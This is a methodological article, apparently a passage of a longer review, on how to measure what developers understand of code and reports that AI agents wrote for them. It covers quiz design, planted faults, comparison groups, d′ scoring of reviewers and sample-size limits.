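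Neither study tested people. An experiment that did is somewhat reassuring (Borg and colleagues, 2026, cited by He and colleagues). Developers who took over code that others had written with AI found it no harder to extend than code written without AI. However, people wrote that code with an assistant's help, so the result may not carry over to code that an agent wrote alone.

### Evidence over months and years

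Hardly any studies have measured understanding more than once, so there is little evidence of how comprehension debt grows or shrinks over time. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes three possible outcomes for developers who use AI for years: their understanding could recover when they work without it, keep declining, or settle at a lower level. None of the studies it covers can distinguish between these outcomes. No dataset shows when a codebase written with AI becomes cheaper to replace than to maintain.

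The longer studies measured things other than comprehension debt. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* surveyed 95 professional engineers twice, six months apart, about their perceptions of their work. A study by He and colleagues used 28 months of one company's records on output and review. It found that AI raised output by about 44% in the company's newer code repositories but by only 12% in those from before 2022, where the effect could be due to chance. People began the older repositories before these tools existed, often in older programming languages, and code that agents wrote from the start is still new, so the difference may not be a sign of debt in ageing code.

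## How to measure what users understand after delegating

Researchers know little about comprehension debt partly because they have seldom tested people on their own work. Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner (2022), in *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments*, reviewed 95 studies from 1979 to 2019. Oertel and colleagues found that none of these studies measured how well people understood code they had produced. The review lists a field study by Sedano in which programmers brought their own code, but Sedano was testing a way to improve code. More often, researchers wrote short snippets themselves or took them from open-source projects.

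Teachers have more experience measuring understanding. Some ask students "questions about learners' code", which software can generate from a student's own program. *Automatically Generating Questions About Scratch Programs* (2025) cites earlier research that linked correct answers to success and retention.

A researcher planning an experiment and a team checking its own work can follow much the same procedure.

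### Step 1: decide what the understanding is for

Someone who has to explain the tournament form to the club's committee needs different knowledge from someone who has to repair it. The tester should therefore first list what people will need to do with the work, such as explain it, find faults in it, modify it or make decisions about it, and then test them on similar tasks.

| Test | Use it for | Strength | How it can mislead |
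|---|---|---|---|
| Recall what the work contains | Finding one's way around | Quick to mark | People can understand code without remembering its names |
| Say what a part is for | Explaining | Quick to mark | General knowledge may be enough |
| Say what would happen if a part changed | Explaining, deciding | Tests cause and effect | People may know the answer just from using the product |
| Find planted faults | Reviewing | Works for almost any code | People may simply remember the original |
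| Extend the work | Modifying | Closest to real work | A better starting product makes it easier |
| Explain freely | Explaining, deciding | Can reveal gaps nobody thought to ask about | Graders may disagree or reward fluent talkers |
| Rate one's own understanding | Deciding where to test further | Takes seconds | People may overestimate all of it |

Of the 95 studies that Wyrich and colleagues reviewed, 77 asked people for information about the code, 11 had them debug it, and only eight had them do maintenance work such as extending it. None examined whether understanding the code affected anything else, so a team can't assume that people with good quiz scores will make good changes. A team that cares about safe changes should include an extension task.

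Some questions that seem sensible measure the wrong thing. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) had five experienced engineers rank eight Java methods by how hard they were to understand. Over three rounds, the engineers read each other's anonymous reasons and revised their rankings. Then 44 students worked through the same methods, and the researchers scored how closely each of 14 measures matched the engineers' order, with 1 meaning the same order and −1 the reverse.

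| Measure | Agreement with the engineers |
|---|---|
| Time to predict the output for a given input | 0.86 |
| Time to write a summary of the method | 0.71 |
| Rating of how hard the task was | 0.64 |
| Rating of how hard the method was | 0.50 |
| Time to answer a question about syntax | −0.21 |
| Accuracy on the question about syntax | −0.37 |

One syntax question asked whether a certain name appeared in a condition. A student could answer it by scanning for the name, without knowing what the method did.

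These figures are rough because they come from only eight methods. They also show which measures can rank pieces of code, but not necessarily which can rank people. A slow answer may mean that the code is hard or that the student is careful. Still, the results are a good reason to ask what code does and to give less weight to questions about which names appear in it.

### Step 2: write questions when everyone's work is different

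A tester can't give everyone the same quiz if each person has built something different. So Balepur and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 12 questions about each student's game after the student submitted it, six testing recall and six testing reasoning.

The reasoning questions covered three parts that every complete game needed: the status line, the rule that centred the page, and the function that drew the board. The model filled in prewritten question templates with names from each student's code. One question was what would happen if only the status line's identifier changed. The right answer was that the status line would never update. The model could adapt the answers if a student's code worked differently, but the right answer had to describe what the code did, even if the student had intended something else. The model skipped any part the student had not attempted.

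The recall questions mixed real items with false ones. For a game with the functions "playTurn" and "setupLogic", the model might add "endTurn" and "resetBoard". For the questions that asked students to recognise their own snippet, the model rewrote the snippet to do the same thing in another way, for instance by looping over a single list of squares instead of rows and columns. The rewritten version had to keep the same style and comments. The answer options in the reasoning questions had to be similar in length, so that students couldn't use length to pick the right one.

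To check their questions, Balepur and colleagues had a web engineer review the templates, and one of the researchers tried them on five working games and five faulty ones. Two students also answered 12 recall questions about code they had never seen. They got 38% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so the wording did not seem to give the answers away. If each student answered all 12, they got 9 of 24 right, and 24 answers are too few to rule out a small giveaway. But the result makes it unlikely that clues in the wording explain why the chatbot students recognised their own snippets 96% of the time.

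The researchers also checked questions from the study itself. For functions and style rules, at least 99% of the recall questions were valid, meaning the real items were in the student's code and the false ones were not. For page elements, about 95% were valid. In a sample of 40 reasoning questions, every listed answer was correct. One question for a chatbot student was about the wrong function, and the researchers found another like it when they checked 30 more questions for chatbot students.

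The published examples still show two weaknesses. One question asked how a style rule for the "body" tag selects its elements, which anyone who knows web styling could answer without having seen the game. Another question, put to an agent student, came with code that included a comment saying the code updated the display to reflect the board, which was almost the right answer. The comment should have made the question easier, so it can't explain why agent students did worse on questions about purpose.

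A tester could catch both problems by giving the same questions and snippets to people with similar skills who have never seen the work. If they do as well as the person who delegated the work, the questions measure general knowledge.

Quiz questions can also contain clues to each other's answers. In a pilot for their study of the Trio library, Shen and Tamkin saw people scrolling through the quiz to find these clues. They then split the quiz across several pages so that no page contained hints to its own questions. They tried five versions of the quiz, checking that each question had a reasonable average score and that people who got it right tended to do well overall.

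### Plant faults that are equally hard to find

Planting faults takes less writing, because the same few kinds fit most programs. Oertel and colleagues used five kinds of mutation: adding or subtracting one, altering a condition, altering a calculation, swapping one named value for another, and changing which branch of the code runs. The mutated code still had to compile, so that participants would need to understand its logic and not just the rules of Java. When two participants had written similar solutions, the experimenter tried to plant similar mutations.

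The experimenter still had to choose mutations by hand, and one reversed condition can be much easier to spot than another. It would be safer for someone who doesn't know how the code was produced to choose them from a fixed list. Each mutation should also make at least one automated test fail, to show that it is a fault.

Oertel and colleagues planted one more mutation in the unseen code than in the rest, so that participants couldn't rely on a fixed number. They acknowledge that this made the comparison somewhat unfair. Varying the number at random in every condition would have served the same purpose without favouring any condition.

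Mutations are small errors in code that was previously correct. Agents can also misunderstand a request or omit part of it, so a study of code review should include those faults too. For example, the tester might remove the tournament form's rule against duplicate names and see whether the developer notices.

### Step 3: choose who to compare

An agent user's score means little without a comparison. If she answers 60% of the questions correctly, she may have learned a lot from reviewing the agent's work, or the questions may be easy for anyone. Each possible comparison measures something different.

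| Compare agent users with people who... | To learn... |
|---|---|
| did the work without AI | how much understanding people lose by delegating |
| used a chat assistant | how much they lose by handing over the whole job instead of getting help |
| have never seen the work | how much they learn by delegating and reviewing |

It is hard to keep a comparison group from using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first online pilot, 35% of the no-AI group used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite an explicit warning. The researchers then moved to a platform where they could check screen recordings. Balepur and colleagues avoided the problem by giving their comparison group a restricted chatbot, though five students tried to prompt it to ignore its restrictions.

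The tester must also decide whether each person works in one condition or several. Having the same people work in every condition stops differences in skill from distorting the comparison, but practice may improve their later results. Varying the order of the conditions deals with this, yet only 45 of the 69 such experiments in the review by Wyrich and colleagues did so. Of the 25 experiments in the review that put different people in each condition, only six balanced the groups by skill or experience.

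Testing the same person repeatedly creates another problem, because only the first comprehension test can be a surprise. Oertel and colleagues solved this by having participants finish all their programming before they began searching the code for bugs. Participants read the task description before learning whether they could use the assistant, so they couldn't read it less carefully because they expected help. The order of tasks varied between participants, but each participant kept the same order in both phases, so the delay between producing code and searching it was roughly equal across tasks. The same design would work for studying agents.

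The tester also has to choose between a surprise test and an announced one. A researcher could tell a random half of the participants about the test in advance and compare the two groups' scores. A team that quizzes people regularly will soon be measuring what they learn when they expect a test, which may be what the team wants.

The developer may not need to understand the tournament form until an organiser complains a month later, so how much people forget also matters. To measure this, the tester could ask each person half the questions on the day and the other half a month later, choosing at random which half comes first. Asking the same questions both times would partly measure what people remembered from the first quiz.

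Prior skill can distort the results even with random assignment, because one small group may be more skilled by chance. A short test beforehand helps researchers account for this. Shen and Tamkin used a warm-up task that took about four minutes on average. Adjusting for how long people took on it barely changed the gap in quiz scores, from 0.738 to 0.725 standard deviations.

The hardest problem is that agents often produce a better first version, which is easier to extend. Balepur and colleagues used a statistical model to separate this advantage from the effect of weaker understanding. Oertel and colleagues made everyone revise their code until it passed the tests. This makes participants' code more alike, but people who need more attempts also spend longer with theirs.

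A study could also give a copy of each agent user's finished product to a stranger with similar skills, then have both people answer the same questions and attempt the same extension. Neither study did this. Since both people have identical code, the difference in their results should mostly reflect what the agent user learned from the job. Repeating the comparison with products that people made by hand would show how much more they learn that way.

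### Step 4: score caution separately from ability

When people search for faults, their scores depend partly on how readily they flag something as faulty. Suppose two reviewers each judge 200 short functions, half of them faulty. Ana flags 80 faulty functions and 20 sound ones. Ben flags 60 faulty functions and seven sound ones. Ana catches more faults, but she also flags more sound functions, so her higher count doesn't show that she is better at telling faulty code from sound code.

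Psychologists separate ability from caution with a measure called sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The formula assumes that the reviewer feels some suspicion about every function, feels more on average about faulty ones, and flags a function once her suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between her average suspicion of faulty functions and of sound ones, so it is 0 if she can't tell them apart.

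The threshold has its own measure, *c* = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]. It is 0 for a reviewer with no bias toward or against flagging and positive for one who is reluctant to flag anything.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Ben | 60% | 7% | 1.73 | 0.61 |

Ana and Ben are almost equally good at telling faulty functions from sound ones, but Ben needs stronger evidence before he flags one. Which approach is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If 10 of 100 functions are faulty, Ana will catch about eight of them and wrongly flag 18 sound ones, while Ben will catch six and wrongly flag about six. Ana is the better choice for a payment system, but Ben may be better for a throwaway page. A training course that only made Ana more reluctant to flag functions could raise her share of correct judgments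 without making her any better at spotting faults.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged assertions written by a language model. Assertions are lines of code that check whether a program's result is right, and half of those shown to the programmers were wrong. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

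This gives a hit rate of 49% and a false alarm rate of 26%, so d′ is about 0.62 and *c* is about 0.33. The programmers were weak at telling correct work from incorrect work, and they also leaned towards accepting what they saw. With the same sensitivity but no such bias, they would have judged about 62% of each kind accurately. These figures are rough, because combining everyone's answers can understate a typical person's sensitivity if some people are more cautious than others.

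A reviewer with a perfect score has an infinite d′, so researchers usually add half to each count of flagged items and one to each total. With four faulty and four sound functions, the highest possible d′ is then 2.56, so researchers can't distinguish a very good reviewer from an excellent one with so few items.

The formula also requires a fixed number of sound items. In the bug hunt, participants could mark any place in the code, so Oertel and colleagues reported false alarms as a share of everything marked, which can't be used in the formula. Asking participants to judge every line or function would solve this.

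Results should report time separately from the number of errors found. The main measure in the bug hunt was seconds per mutation found, so a person who found one mutation in 30 seconds and gave up would score better than a person who found all four in 160 seconds, or 40 seconds per mutation. Participants who found none received their total search time as a score, as if they had found one.

Two people should grade each free-form explanation without knowing which tool its writer used. They may still disagree. Arvan and colleagues practised on a shared sample before grading students' summaries from 1 to 5, yet their agreement was only 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A checklist makes grading more consistent. Balepur and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro grade games against 15 specific rules, and its agreement with one of the researchers on 20 games was 0.96.

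### Reports and data analyses

The same procedure should work for other delegated tasks, though most of these tests were developed for code. Suppose an agent analyses three years of bookings and writes a report for the sports club on which venues to keep.

| Test | Venue report | Booking analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Which of these reasons does the report give for dropping the sports hall? | Which bookings did the analysis leave out? |
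| Purpose | Why does it compare cost per player instead of total cost? | Why does it use the median instead of the mean? |
| What-if | Which recommendation would change if the hall halved its rent? | How would the result change if cancelled bookings counted? |
| Planted fault | Reverse a comparison, or remove a venue | Remove a filter, or count some bookings twice |
| Extension | Answer a new question from the committee | Add another year of data |

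A test with outsiders is especially useful for reports, because anyone can guess that a club might drop a venue for being expensive. The false options should be equally plausible reasons. Some questions will have more than one defensible answer, so two people who know the subject should agree on the answers before anyone takes the test.

For the analysis, the tester could show the user five bookings and ask what average the method would produce. This is similar to predicting a program's output, the task that worked best for Arvan and colleagues, but it doesn't require reading code.

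Measuring whether users notice omissions requires specific questions. Kaufman and colleagues asked programmers to rate how completely each assertion covered a function's behaviour. The ratings correlated at only 0.18 with a measure of how many bugs the assertion could detect. Asking users "how complete is this report?" may work no better. Researchers can learn more by removing from the report a venue that the request mentioned and recording who notices.

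### Checking a team

A team can check what its engineers understand without a control group. It could ask two engineers to explain the same file. For a more exact check, someone could write three questions about each of a few recent changes by agents. The person who accepted the change and a colleague who may have to take over would both answer them. If neither can answer a question, the team has found something to study or write down.

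Three questions are far too few to rank people. Someone who can answer 70% of all possible questions will get all three right about 34% of the time, and at most one right about 22% of the time. People who fear a bad score may also prepare for the quiz or avoid it, so the results are best used to find gaps in the team's knowledge.

### The limits of small, short studies

Half the studies in the review by Wyrich and colleagues had 34 participants or fewer, and about half used only students. As a rule of thumb, a study comparing two groups needs about 16/*d*² people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations.

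| Gap in standard deviations | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 400 |

A study with 25 people in each group will usually miss a moderate gap. Small studies can also exaggerate the size of a gap. In a pilot with 20 people, Shen and Tamkin found a gap of 1.7 standard deviations. They sensibly planned the main study around a gap half that size, and found one of 0.74 standard deviations.

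An experiment that lasts an hour or two can't show how much people will understand after a year of changes, and a test that uses only single methods can't show whether they understand how the parts of a large system depend on each other.

Results from older models are hard to apply to current agents, and could either overestimate or underestimate how much users understand. Oertel and colleagues point out that people using a stronger model may have fewer mistakes to fix, and so learn less about the code. But a stronger model might also write code closer to what they expect, which would make it easier to understand. Finding out requires repeating the experiment with a current agent, and both Balepur and colleagues and Oertel and colleagues have published materials for doing so. A repeat also needs a new comparison group, because otherwise a change in the results could come from the participants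 instead of the agent.
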